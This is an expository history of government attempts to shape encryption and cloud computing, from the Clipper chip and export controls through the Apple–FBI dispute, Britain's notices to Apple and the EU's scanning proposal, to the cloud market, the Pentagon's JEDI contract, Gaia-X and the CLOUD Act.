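Escrow helped the police but gave buyers very little, and it exposed them to the risk that somebody would steal or misuse the stored keys. Skipjack was stronger than DES, but companies could already buy strong encryption in the United States without giving anyone a copy of the key. The chip also put manufacturers at a disadvantage abroad, because foreign customers were unlikely to want a telephone that American officials could unlock. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw that let users bypass the escrow feature.

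Many people also feared that the voluntary scheme would become compulsory. NIST replied that the administration would not propose laws to limit encryption. But in April 1993 the White House had left legal restrictions open, calling them a "fundamental policy question" for a later review. FBI files that became public in 1995 suggested that the bureau wanted to go beyond a voluntary scheme.

One industry group and 20 individuals objected that criminals would not use a phone they knew the police could tap. But plenty of criminals talk on ordinary telephones that they know the police can tap. The scheme could have worked only if Clipper phones had dominated the market, so that people used them without thinking. Fewer than 17,000 devices were sold. NIST expected the escrow system to cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

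In July 1996 the administration tried again with "key recovery", which worked in software and let private companies hold the keys, but manufacturers rejected that too. The government had more success as a customer, since no private buyer had to agree. In 1995 it specified 750,000 encryption cards containing Skipjack for the Defense Department's message system.

Clipper changed one product, the telephone AT&T had announced in 1992. AT&T put the government's chip into it. Without Clipper, the company would probably have sold a DES version that the police could not easily unscramble. The phone might not have sold well in either case, since surveys in the 1990s found that surprisingly few people used encryption regularly.

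### Export limits on key length

Companies could sell any encryption inside the United States but needed permission to export it. The National Research Council identified two purposes behind the controls. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption around the world, which senior intelligence officials accepted they could not prevent. The other was to learn about commercial products and influence their design, since every exporter had to show its product to the government.

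| From | Key length that most software companies could export | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 40 bits | Mass-market software using one of two approved algorithms |
| End of 1996 | 56 bits | The company promised to build in key recovery within two years |
| Late 1998 | 56 bits, with longer keys for foreign subsidiaries and some industries | One government review of the product |
| January 2000 | Any length | One government review, and no sales to embargoed countries |

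Before 1996, the general limit on exported encryption was 40 bits, but banks could get much stronger products, and the State Department usually allowed American companies to send such products to their own foreign offices. Nobody could tell the National Research Council's committee why the general limit was 40 bits. The committee found no technical analysis behind the figure and concluded that it was most likely a political compromise.

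Forty-bit encryption soon looked very weak. In the summer of 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit message in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1996 an MIT undergraduate did the same in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer. At that machine's speed, trying every 56-bit key would have taken about 2,700 years.

The export limit also weakened the encryption that Americans used, though the law did not restrict them. Software companies made about half their sales abroad, and supporting two versions of each product was expensive. Netscape sold a version of its popular web browser in American shops that could use 128-bit keys. Foreigners could download the free version from the internet, so Netscape limited it to 40 bits, and far more Americans used that version because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped a 40-bit module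 with a new version of Windows worldwide and left American customers to replace it themselves, which many probably did not do.

Exporters also complained about uncertainty. They often could not find out in advance whether a product would be approved, and officials could classify the reasons for a refusal. The State Department even claimed control over software that contained no encryption if it had an interface for customers to add it.

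In November 1993 Representative Maria Cantwell, whose Washington state district was near Microsoft's headquarters, introduced a bill to relax the rules on exporting encryption. Two days before a vote, Vice President Al Gore wrote to her that the administration was preparing its own proposal on escrowed keys, and she dropped the bill. That proposal became a key-recovery scheme, which companies rejected.

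In 1996 the National Research Council published a report on encryption by a 16-member committee, chaired by Kenneth Dam, a law professor and former deputy secretary of state. Thirteen members had security clearances, and after seeing the secret evidence they concluded that the public could debate encryption policy sensibly without it. This undercut officials' familiar argument that critics would change their minds if they knew what the NSA knew.

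The National Research Council's *NRC Cryptography Report* (1996) said that no law should bar any form of encryption inside the United States and that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. It opposed aggressive promotion of key escrow but accepted pilot projects, according to Tech Monitor. It was more cautious about exports, recommending that the government relax its controls but keep some of them. Companies should be able to export 56-bit DES easily, it said, and stronger products should get quick approval if they were going to companies that were on an approved list and would decrypt information on lawful request.

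The committee thought 56-bit DES would probably be good enough for most purposes for another decade, because only well-funded organisations could break it. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an advocacy group, broke a DES message in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that had cost less than $250,000. The committee had underestimated how soon a private group could afford the attack. 56-bit DES was the strongest encryption most foreign customers could buy from American companies, and it was not safe against a moderately rich opponent.

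### Zimmermann, Bernstein and code as speech

Software, unlike hardware, could leave the country without passing through a port. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a freelance programmer who feared that the government was about to restrict encryption, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with public keys. Copies spread abroad over the internet, and volunteers as far apart as Amsterdam and Auckland helped write the next version. In 1993 federal prosecutors began investigating whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition. They dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then anyone with an internet connection could get PGP, so convicting him would not have brought the program back under control.

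Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wrote an encryption algorithm while he was a graduate student at Berkeley. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish his program. He sued in 1995, arguing that the rule was a prior restraint, or censorship before publication.

A federal district judge in San Francisco ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech protected by the First Amendment. She later held that the licensing system was unconstitutional because it let officials block publication without firm deadlines or review by a court. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her ruling by two votes to one. That September the full court granted the government's request for a rehearing and withdrew the panel's opinion, but the Commerce Department issued looser rules before the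 rehearing took place.

Bernstein won every ruling on the merits, but the appeals court opinion that people usually quote did not survive as precedent. Vermeer gives such cases part of the credit for ending the controls. The cases probably mattered less than pressure from companies, because the appeals panel had ruled only on source code, and software companies wanted to sell finished products.

The January 2000 rules let companies export consumer encryption products with keys of any length after one government review, and let programmers post freely available source code online if they notified the government. Exports to embargoed countries remained banned. Bills to loosen the controls had been before Congress for years, but they stopped after the new rules, as did most of the industry's complaints.

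### The wiretap law that worked

In October 1994, eight months after NIST adopted the Clipper standard, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act. Digital switches and services such as call forwarding were making telephone calls harder to tap. The Act required carriers to build their networks so that they could pick out one customer's calls and deliver them to investigators who had a court order. Congress authorised $500 million to pay for changes to existing equipment, and a court could fine a carrier up to $10,000 a day for not complying.

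Carriers argued for years about cost and technical details, and the FCC moved the deadline from October 1998 to June 2000. But the carriers built the wiretap access, and police kept tapping telephones as the networks became digital.

The Act directed companies to build something they would otherwise have skipped, as Clipper had tried to do. The main difference was that the Act did not need anyone to choose the product. Every carrier had to comply, so none could win customers by offering a line that the police could not tap, and a customer in Ohio could not get local telephone service from a Swiss company. Carriers already held licences, ran equipment in known buildings, and had been carrying out wiretap orders for decades. Software companies, by contrast, had many foreign customers, and a programmer could give away a competing product. Leung adds that carriers worked mostly at a national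 scale under industry-specific rules and drew less public attention than the big technology companies.

The Act was also less ambitious than Clipper. A carrier had to decrypt a call only if it had supplied the encryption and held the key, and the law exempted "information services", which then covered most of the internet. Police could therefore get a copy of any call on the telephone network, but if the caller used a DES phone, the copy would still be encrypted. The Act succeeded partly because Congress did not try to solve the hardest problem, which was encryption that callers supplied themselves.

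If Congress had made Clipper compulsory, the mandate might have worked on telephones from large manufacturers, but it would probably have done little about software. The National Research Council argued in 1996 that a ban on encryption without escrow would be largely unenforceable. People could encrypt a message with their own program before putting it through an approved device, or download what they needed from a foreign site. Police might not be able to prove that a file was encrypted, because a compressed file can look much the same.

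### Did the controls fail?

Critics of the export controls pointed out that foreigners could get encryption elsewhere. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. Many were American, and the company had obtained physical copies of fewer than a tenth of the products whose brochures it had collected. The National Research Council's committee read some of the foreign brochures and found serious weaknesses in the products. One British program accepted a single-character key, but the committee did not think similar American programs were any better.

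Most customers wanted encryption built into a browser or word processor rather than sold as a separate program, and American companies dominated that market. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, released in January 1996, found no general-purpose software with encryption from any foreign manufacturer. So people willing to take the trouble could get around the controls, as critics said, but most others could not. The committee concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad to a "nontrivial" extent. Vermeer similarly thinks they very likely limited its spread, but that the people intelligence agencies worried about most could still get it. Major powers wrote their own codes and did not need American software.

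The claim that the controls delayed strong encryption for a decade is harder to support. Ordinary people had little use for encryption until they began to shop and send email online in the mid-1990s. Netscape was offering 128-bit keys to Americans by early 1996, and foreigners could get them freely from 2000, so the delay for web browsers was about four or five years. Even that estimate holds only if foreign customers would have used strong encryption had it been available. Few Americans used it, though no law stopped them, and most web pages were sent unencrypted for well over a decade after the controls ended. Without the controls, American companies would probably have sold 56-bit software abroad from the early 1990s and stronger products a few years later.

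A delay of a few years counts as a partial success, because intelligence officials told the committee they wanted delay. Officials may also have reduced their goals over time. In 1979 Inman wanted limits on what academics could publish, but by 1996 senior officials were saying that they had only ever expected a delay. Its value depends on which messages the NSA read because of it, and that information is not in the public record. The controls probably also achieved their second purpose, letting the government examine commercial products, for as long as exporters needed case-by-case approval.

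The delay also harmed people the controls were supposed to protect. To serve foreign customers, engineers had written weak "export-grade" options into common internet standards, and many systems kept them long after anyone needed them. In 2015, Vermeer notes, government cybersecurity officials were warning about attacks that used these options. In 2023, researchers traced flaws in a radio system that police and emergency services use in many countries to the same practice of weakening encryption for export.

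## Encryption since 2013 and demands for access to private data

For years after the export limits ended, most people still sent their messages unencrypted. That began to change in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists thousands of secret documents. Reporters learned from them that the NSA and GCHQ had copied data moving between Google's data centres. They also learned that the NSA had kept looking for ways around encryption after the Clipper chip failed, and was spending about $250 million a year on a project to influence the design of commercial products.

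American companies needed to reassure their foreign customers. Google encrypted the links between its data centres. In September 2014 Apple tied the encryption of most data on an iPhone to the owner's passcode, so it could no longer open a locked phone for the police. In April 2016 Facebook's WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption for its billion users. This means only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company carrying the message cannot read it.

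None of these people had to choose encryption, or even know that they had it. Few people had bothered to set it up in the 1990s, but now a handful of companies did it for them. Those companies were obvious targets for governments, because getting Apple or Facebook to comply would affect hundreds of millions of users at once. But either company could afford a very long lawsuit.

### Apple and the FBI, 2016

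On 2 December 2015 a married couple shot dead 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and later died in a gunfight with police. The FBI recovered an iPhone that the husband's employer, the county health department, had issued to him. The county agreed to a search, but nobody knew the passcode. The phone could wipe itself after ten wrong guesses, and it forced longer and longer waits between attempts.

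On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software for that one phone. The software would switch off the wiping and the added delays, and let the FBI enter passcode guesses from a computer. An iPhone runs only system software that Apple has signed with its own cryptographic key, so the FBI could not use a program it wrote itself. The hardware needed about 80 milliseconds to check each guess, so a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in under a quarter of an hour.

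The order rested on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to their work. In 1977 the Supreme Court had used it to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Justice Department argued that Apple was as closely connected to the case as the telephone company had been, that the burden on Apple was small, and that Apple could keep the software on its own premises.

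Apple refused. It estimated that writing the software would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks, a small burden for a company of its size, but it had better arguments about precedent and law. Prosecutors were already seeking help with about a dozen other iPhones, so the software was unlikely to be used only once. Apple also argued that Congress had deliberately declined to give officials this power in the 1994 wiretap law, and that forcing programmers to write code was compelled speech. On 29 February a magistrate judge in Brooklyn rejected a similar request in a drugs case, largely on the ground that Congress had declined to grant this power.

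The California court never ruled on the dispute. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had shown the FBI another method. A week later it said it had accessed the phone's data and withdrew its request for Apple's help. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2018 that one FBI unit had known of a supplier close to a solution, but nobody had asked the unit for help until shortly before the government went to court. The head of another unit was unhappy when the FBI got the method, because it ended the case against Apple.

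The FBI got the data but not the legal precedent it wanted. It would probably have opened the phone at about the same time without going to court. Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein drafted a bill to make companies comply with such orders but never formally introduced it.

### How many investigations did encryption block?

Encryption did hinder police investigations. Manhattan's district attorney reported in November 2015 that his office had been unable to carry out about 111 search warrants for iPhones in a little over a year, in cases that included homicide and child abuse. After a Saudi air force trainee killed three sailors at Pensacola, Florida, in December 2019, the FBI needed more than four months to get into his two iPhones and learn that he had been in contact with al-Qaeda for years.

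The FBI's best-known figure for locked devices was wrong, however. Its director, Christopher Wray, repeatedly said that in the 2017 fiscal year agents had failed to open 7,775 devices they had legal authority to search. In May 2018 the Washington Post reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000, and the FBI admitted overcounting. It blamed programming errors that made it count the same phones several times across three databases.

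Even the lower figure is large, but it counts locked devices, not failed investigations. Detectives can often get the same messages from a cloud backup or the other person's phone, and many can buy tools to get into the locked device. Upturn, a research group, found in 2020 that at least 2,000 American law enforcement agencies had bought tools for extracting data from phones.

Encrypted messaging is harder to get around because it can hide the crime as well as the evidence. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects American companies' reports of child abuse material, counted about 36 million incidents in 2023 and about 29 million in 2024. It linked part of the fall to the decision by Meta, Facebook's parent company, to make end-to-end encryption the default on Messenger in December 2023. The totals include many copies of the same images, so they are a poor measure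 of how many children were harmed, but they are the strongest evidence that encryption took away information investigators used to have.

### Australia's 2018 law

Australia passed the kind of statute that the FBI lacked. The Assistance and Access Act of December 2018 covers any provider with even one user in the country and gives officials three instruments:

- A technical assistance request asks a company to help voluntarily and protects it from being sued for doing so.
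- A technical assistance notice compels a company to use an ability it already has.
- A technical capability notice compels it to build a new one, with the approval of two ministers.

Companies that disobey a notice face fines of up to about A$10 million. A notice cannot require a "systemic weakness", which includes a new ability to decrypt messages across a whole class of technology, but officials may ask for a weakness aimed at one person's device. Critics doubted that engineers could build a targeted weakness without creating a systemic one, and Signal, an American non-profit messaging service, said it could not build a way in for Australia.

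Agencies used the law sparingly at first. The government's annual reports list seven voluntary requests in 2018–19 and eleven in 2019–20, for offences that included drug trafficking and organised crime, and no compulsory notices. Companies may have cooperated because agencies could compel them, or agencies may mostly have wanted help that companies would have given anyway. The published numbers are consistent with both explanations. Australian police also credited the Act with helping them in an operation that ended in June 2021 with more than 800 arrests worldwide. The FBI had secretly run Anom, a company selling encrypted phones to criminals, so police did not need to persuade a supplier to help.

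### Salt Typhoon

Late in 2024 American officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group they tied to the Chinese government, had broken into at least eight American telecommunications companies, a count they soon raised to nine. The hackers collected large numbers of call records and listened to some calls by people in politics and government. They also copied information about court-ordered wiretaps, which the 1994 law requires carriers to be able to carry out.

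Critics of mandated access had warned for decades that access built for the police would attract spies. The Salt Typhoon hacks support this warning, although the hackers exploited weak security across the networks and did not need the wiretap systems to get in. On 3 December 2024 a senior official at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, told reporters that "encryption is your friend". Later that month CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, and named Signal as an example.

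The FBI did not fully change its position. Its official on the same call recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, the bureau's term for encryption that a company can undo when a court orders it, a definition that excludes Signal. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that the 1994 law obliged carriers to secure their networks, but it withdrew the ruling that November under a new chairman.

### Britain's notices to Apple

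A few weeks after CISA's advice, Britain ordered Apple to preserve access to encrypted data. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to help investigators. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company is forbidden to reveal it.

The target was Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Apple normally encrypts iCloud data but keeps the keys, so it can hand over a customer's photos or phone backups when the law requires. With the setting on, only the customer's devices hold the keys for most data. Apple still holds the keys for email, contacts and calendars, according to anoni.net's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

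The Washington Post revealed the notice on 7 February 2025, and press reports said it covered users worldwide. Later that month Apple stopped British customers from turning the setting on and said existing users there would eventually have to turn it off. It kept the setting everywhere else. iMessage stayed end-to-end encrypted in Britain, but a customer who uses ordinary iCloud backup also gives Apple the means to read those messages.

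American officials objected because the reported demand reached Americans' data. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review, and President Trump compared the demand to something "you hear about with China", according to Martin (2026) in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*. The United States had leverage because a 2019 agreement lets British agencies demand data directly from American companies, provided that they do not target Americans. By late 2024 British agencies had used the agreement more than 20,000 times, while American agencies had used it on British companies 63 times. In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand.

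Britain then issued another notice, limited to British users. Its date is uncertain. The Jerusalem Post's *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data* puts it in July without giving a year. The timeline in Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* dates the Financial Times report of the notice to 1 October 2025.

Apple had challenged the first notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance. In April 2025 the tribunal refused to keep the whole case secret, and in October it dismissed the challenge because circumstances had changed. Liberty (2026), a civil rights group with its own claim against the government, announced in August 2026 that Apple had complained again. Apple questions whether the government can use the 2016 Act at all to regulate the privacy features a company sells,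 and whether the notice intrudes on private life more than its purpose requires.

The government still would neither confirm nor deny that any notice existed. On 19 November 2026, in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), three judges of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal rejected that position and confirmed that Apple had received one. They inferred that officials had authorised the briefings behind stories in the British press, and wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about the notice (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). The notice's contents remain secret, and the judges have not yet considered whether it is lawful. They are likely to do so in the first half of 2027, unless the government withdraws the notice first, which it is free to do.

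A government spokesperson said that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its existing ability to help the police. Apple has that ability for new British customers, because it holds their keys, but not for those who turned on the stronger setting before February 2025. As of late November 2026, Apple had set no deadline for those customers to switch it off. Without the notice, British customers could still choose the setting, though probably only a minority would have.

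The British government has partly succeeded. It stopped Apple from offering a product in Britain, but Apple says it has never built a back door and never will. If the first notice applied to users worldwide, that part of the attempt failed.

### The European scanning proposal

In May 2022 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a law that could require companies to search private messages, including encrypted ones, for child abuse material. Companies usually find known images by turning each file into a short code, called a hash, and comparing it with a database of codes from confirmed abuse images. End-to-end encryption prevents this on a company's servers, so the search would have to happen on the user's phone before the message is encrypted, a method called client-side scanning.

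Child protection groups point out that hashing detects known images effectively without anyone reading the rest of a conversation. Security researchers argued in 2021 that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across everyone's devices. Nothing in the method limits it to abuse images, since whoever controls the database decides what phones scan for. Software that looks for new images, or for adults grooming children, has to classify content it has never seen, so it will make more mistakes.

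In 2023 the European Parliament rejected scanning of encrypted messages. The Council, which represents the member states, dropped mandatory scanning orders from its position in late 2025. The remaining dispute is mostly about voluntary scanning of unencrypted messages, which EU privacy law forbids without a special exemption. eucrim's *CSAM Regulation* records that Parliament voted 311 to 228 in March 2026 against extending the exemption, which lapsed on 3 April. In July the EU restored it until April 2028. The *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) excludes any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied".

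By the end of November negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law too, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). At least nine governments wanted companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wanted to allow searches only of specific suspects, only for known images and only with a judge's approval. Then on 1 December a leaked paper from Ireland, which chairs the Council, proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the voluntary scheme. The journalist Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that Germany's bar association had warned this could allow client-side scanning after all. The next negotiating session is due on 8 December 2026.

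If the permanent law allows only voluntary scanning, the EU will have done little to change what companies do, because Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo already scan by choice and the exemption lets them continue. The Commission wanted to require companies to search encrypted messages, but legislators have so far blocked this without any company needing to leave the market.

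### Market access without a home company

Within its own borders, Britain got further with Apple than the FBI did, even though Britain has no phone maker or messaging company of comparable size and Apple answers first to the US government. The FBI's 2016 attempt did not change any Apple product. The FBI relied on a general law from 1789, whereas Britain had a statute written for such demands.

Home governments can also apply pressure less publicly. Reuters reported in January 2020 that Apple had dropped a plan for end-to-end encrypted backups about two years earlier, after the FBI objected. A former employee suggested that Apple may instead have feared that customers would lock themselves out. Apple introduced the feature in December 2022. If the FBI's objections caused the delay, they kept the feature from customers everywhere for several years, whereas Britain's legal order has removed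 it only from British customers.

The concessions a foreign government can win by controlling access to its market seem to depend on how easily a company can treat that country separately and what the company would lose by leaving. When the EU made Apple put a standard charging port on the iPhone in 2023, Apple changed the phone worldwide because two designs would have cost more than one. But Apple can turn off an iCloud setting in one country at little cost. WhatsApp told an Indian court in 2024 that it would leave India, its largest market, if the government forced it to break encryption. WhatsApp and Signal had made similar threats in Britain in 2023 over a law on message scanning. Apple assembles most of its phones in China, so China has never had to take such threats from Apple very seriously. A Chinese company runs iCloud for customers in mainland China and stores their data inside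 the country.

A government therefore has less leverage over how a foreign company's product works worldwide, but not necessarily over what its own residents can buy. It can also come under pressure from the company's home government. In Britain's case, that pressure did more to narrow the first notice than anything that had happened in court.

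## Cloud computing and its government customers, 2006–2026

The British dispute over iCloud concerned photos and phone backups that people keep on Apple's computers instead of their own. Businesses and government departments also keep data on other companies' computers, on a far larger scale and mostly with three American firms. Governments have bought from those firms, funded rivals to them and passed laws about the data they hold.

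### Renting computers, and why three companies dominate

Cloud computing means getting computing resources on demand over a network from a provider that owns the machines. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) describes three kinds of service. Customers can rent infrastructure, such as storage or virtual computers on which they install their own software. They can also rent a platform of tools for building and running their own programs, or use finished applications such as office software and videoconferencing.

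Amazon began selling storage and virtual computers through Amazon Web Services (AWS) in 2006. Google followed in 2008, and Microsoft opened its service, Azure, to paying customers in 2010.

Renting saves money partly because customers are busy at different times. Suppose 100 companies each need 100 servers on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much demand varies) of 50. If each wants a margin of three standard deviations, it must own 250 servers, for a total of 25,000. If their demands vary independently, one provider can serve them all with the same margin using 11,500. Real customers are often busy at the same time, so the saving is smaller. A fairly small provider can capture most of it, so pooling is a better explanation of why companies rent computers than of why they rent them from Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

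Fixed costs explain more of that. A provider has to write the same software whether it has a thousand customers or a million, and needs data centres in every region it serves. In Digitalisation World's *European cloud providers double in size but lose market share*, John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group called this "a game of scale" and said the three companies had invested over €14 billion in European facilities in four quarters. By July 2025, according to Synergy's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025), American cloud companies were investing about €10 billion there a quarter. Customers also find it hard to leave. A program written around Amazon's database will not run unchanged on Microsoft's, and for years providers charged customers to move their data out.

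Businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon took 26% of it, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). A year earlier their combined share was 63% of a $107 billion market, according to *Cloud Market Share Trends* (Synergy Research Group, 2025), so they have lost a little market share to newer companies selling computing for AI. The three hold about 70% of the European market. European providers hold about 15%, and the largest, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2% each.

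### The Pentagon's ten-billion-dollar contract

American intelligence agencies were early buyers of cloud computing. In 2013 the CIA agreed to pay Amazon up to $600 million to build a private cloud that the agencies could use for secret work. IBM challenged the award and lost. Amazon had little reason to build a cloud cut off from the public internet for any other customer, so the government steered the technology by buying it.

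In July 2018 the Defense Department invited bids for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, a contract worth up to $10 billion over as long as ten years. One company would supply computing for unclassified, secret and top-secret data, including portable machines for troops in the field. The department guaranteed the winner only $1 million, and the rest depended on how much the armed forces chose to order.

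Federal law normally requires a contract of that size and kind to be awarded to several companies. Officials argued that a single supplier would be quicker and safer, because using several would mean connecting their clouds securely and running a competition for each order. Rivals answered that the department would depend too heavily on whichever company it chose. Both arguments had some force, but the officials' case weakened with each year that litigation over the single award continued.

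Google dropped out in October 2018, saying that the work might conflict with its AI principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications. Oracle sued over the single award, the former Amazon employees who had worked on the project inside the Pentagon, and minimum requirements that it could not meet, including a set of data centres at least 150 miles apart. In July 2019 a judge of the Court of Federal Claims found that the department's legal justification for a single award was flawed, but Oracle lost because it would have failed the minimum requirements anyway.

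By July 2019, Amazon and Microsoft were the only bidders left for JEDI, the Defense Department's cloud computing contract. President Trump, who had often attacked Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, said that month that he was hearing complaints about the contract and would look at it closely. On 25 October the department chose Microsoft. Amazon sued, alleging that the president had pressed officials to deny it the work. In February 2020 a judge stopped Microsoft from starting because she thought Amazon was likely to show that evaluators had misjudged the data storage part of Microsoft's bid. The department reviewed the bids and chose Microsoft again that September.

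The Pentagon's inspector general reported in April 2020 that the White House had not pressured the evaluators. But the White House had limited what senior officials could tell investigators about their conversations with the president, so the finding was not conclusive.

The department cancelled JEDI on 6 July 2021 and said that its needs had changed. They had, to some extent, but the order of events suggests that the lawsuit mattered more. In January the department had warned Congress that the contract's future would be in doubt if the court let Amazon pursue its claim about the president. The court let the claim proceed in April.

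The replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, went to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022. It has a ceiling of $9 billion, covers the same three levels of secrecy, and lets the department have the four companies compete for each order. All the main contenders had won a place, so none had a reason to sue. The department had placed more than $1 billion of orders by the end of 2024.

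The Pentagon therefore got a cloud for all three classification levels, but from four suppliers and about five years after it had decided to move quickly. If it had split the contract in 2018, it could probably have started years earlier. In the meantime the Army and Air Force bought commercial cloud services under their own contracts, so the delay limited their access to a common system more than their access to computing.

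Companies built new services to win government contracts. Amazon opened a cloud for secret data in 2017, and Microsoft and later Google and Oracle built classified services too. The Pentagon's JEDI contract alone was too small to change much else. Its maximum of about $1 billion a year would have added about 3% to Amazon's 2019 cloud sales.

A large government customer can still get a supplier to correct a fault if the fault is publicly embarrassing. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department systems. American "digital escorts" with security clearances entered the engineers' commands but often lacked the skill to judge them. Several department officials said they had never heard of the arrangement, although the department had been buying from Microsoft for years. Microsoft said within days that it had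 stopped using China-based staff for this work.

### Cloudwatt and Numergy

The French government tried to create a cloud supplier instead of choosing an existing one. Its project, Andromède, was meant to produce one national company that French businesses and ministries could trust with sensitive data. The industrial partners quarreled, and in 2012 the state backed two companies instead.

| | Cloudwatt | Numergy |
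|---|---|---|
| Main owner | Orange, the former telephone monopoly (44%) | SFR, a rival telephone company (47%) |
| Other company | Thales, a defence manufacturer (22%) | Bull, a computer maker (20%) |
| State's share | 33%, for €75 million | 33%, for €75 million |
| What happened | Orange bought out the others in 2015 and closed the service in early 2020 | SFR took full control in 2016 and absorbed it |

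The state invested through the Caisse des Dépôts, a public bank. Cloud Temple's *Sovereign cloud should it be a matter of state* recalls that the two companies had promised combined sales of nearly €1 billion in 2017. Cloudwatt sold €2 million in 2014. (Cloud Temple is a competing French provider and calls the project a shipwreck, but the sales figure is hard to argue with.)

The plan depended on size, but the state had split it between two rival companies. Both had to build their services from scratch while Amazon was cutting prices, and Orange already had its own business cloud competing for some of the same customers. Weak demand probably did the most damage. The government bought shares in the companies but did not require its own ministries to buy their services, and private customers had little reason to choose a new service with fewer features.

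That preference for established suppliers has lasted. American companies account for nearly 80% of purchases from the fifty largest suppliers of software to public bodies, according to records of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. The state has also built two clouds, Nubo at the finance ministry and Pi at the interior ministry, and opened them to other departments. They have cost about €55 million, according to another record of the Assemblée nationale. The government can tell ministries to use them, so they don't need to win customers from Amazon.

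French customers would have had much the same choice without the subsidy. OVH, a hosting company that the government had passed over in 2012, kept growing with private money and now sells about €1 billion a year, roughly the 2017 sales that Cloudwatt and Numergy had promised.

### Gaia-X

In 2019 and 2020, Germany and France started Gaia-X, a project to set common technical rules for cloud services rather than create a new cloud company. Its founders, 11 German and 11 French organisations, wanted customers to be able to combine services from many providers, check who controlled each one, and switch providers without rebuilding everything. If that worked, a group of smaller European firms could together offer what Amazon offered alone.

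The association admitted foreign companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Huawei and Alibaba, but only European members could sit on its board. The French provider Scaleway left in November 2021, complaining that the large foreign companies were slowing the project down. Excluding them would also have caused problems, because most of the customers whose data the rules were supposed to free kept it with those companies.

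Gaia-X produced specifications, labels that show buyers how far a service is under European control, and software for checking whether a provider meets the rules. It also helped industries set up shared "data spaces". The best known is the car industry's Catena-X, which manufacturers use to exchange information about parts and carbon emissions. These are useful, but they did not give European customers a serious alternative to the American clouds.

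European providers had 29% of their home market in 2017 and 15% in 2022, and their share has barely moved since. According to Synergy Research Group, their revenue more than tripled between 2017 and 2024, but the whole European market grew sixfold to €61 billion. Computer Weekly's *European IT providers struggle to capitalise on continent-wide growth in cloud demand* described the same pattern in 2020, before Gaia-X had delivered anything, so it would be unfair to blame the project for the decline. There is equally little reason to credit it with the stable share since 2022, which Synergy attributes to local firms having settled into serving customers with particular local needs.

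In Digitalisation World's *European cloud providers suffer market share losses*, Dinsdale compared Gaia-X to King Canute trying to stop the tide. Newman (2025) reported in *EU Cloud and AI Development Act to tackle EU's 'sad story'* that a senior Commission official had called the EU's wider record in developing large cloud companies a "sad story".

### Microsoft's data in Dublin and the CLOUD Act

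In December 2013, a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant in a drugs investigation for the contents of a Microsoft email account. Microsoft handed over the records it held in the United States but refused to retrieve the messages, which were on a server in Dublin.

The warrant was issued under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which did not mention data stored abroad. The government argued that location was irrelevant, since Microsoft's staff could retrieve the messages from the United States. Microsoft argued that a search happens where the data is, and that an American warrant does not apply in Ireland. It also pointed to a treaty under which American police could ask the Irish authorities for help.

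After losing twice, Microsoft won in July 2016 before a panel of the federal appeals court in New York. The court split four to four on whether to rehear the case, so the ruling stood. Judges elsewhere disagreed with it, partly because Google automatically moved pieces of customers' files among data centres, so a message might not be in any one country long enough for police to ask for help there.

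The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018. Before it could decide, Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, known as the CLOUD Act, inside a $1.3 trillion spending law that President Trump signed on 23 March. The Act has two main parts:

- A provider under American jurisdiction must hand over data that is in its "possession, custody, or control" when it receives a valid order, wherever the data is stored.
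- The United States can make agreements with other governments that let each side's investigators go directly to the other's companies. Britain and Australia have such agreements in force. (Britain's was the one that gave Washington leverage in the Apple dispute.)

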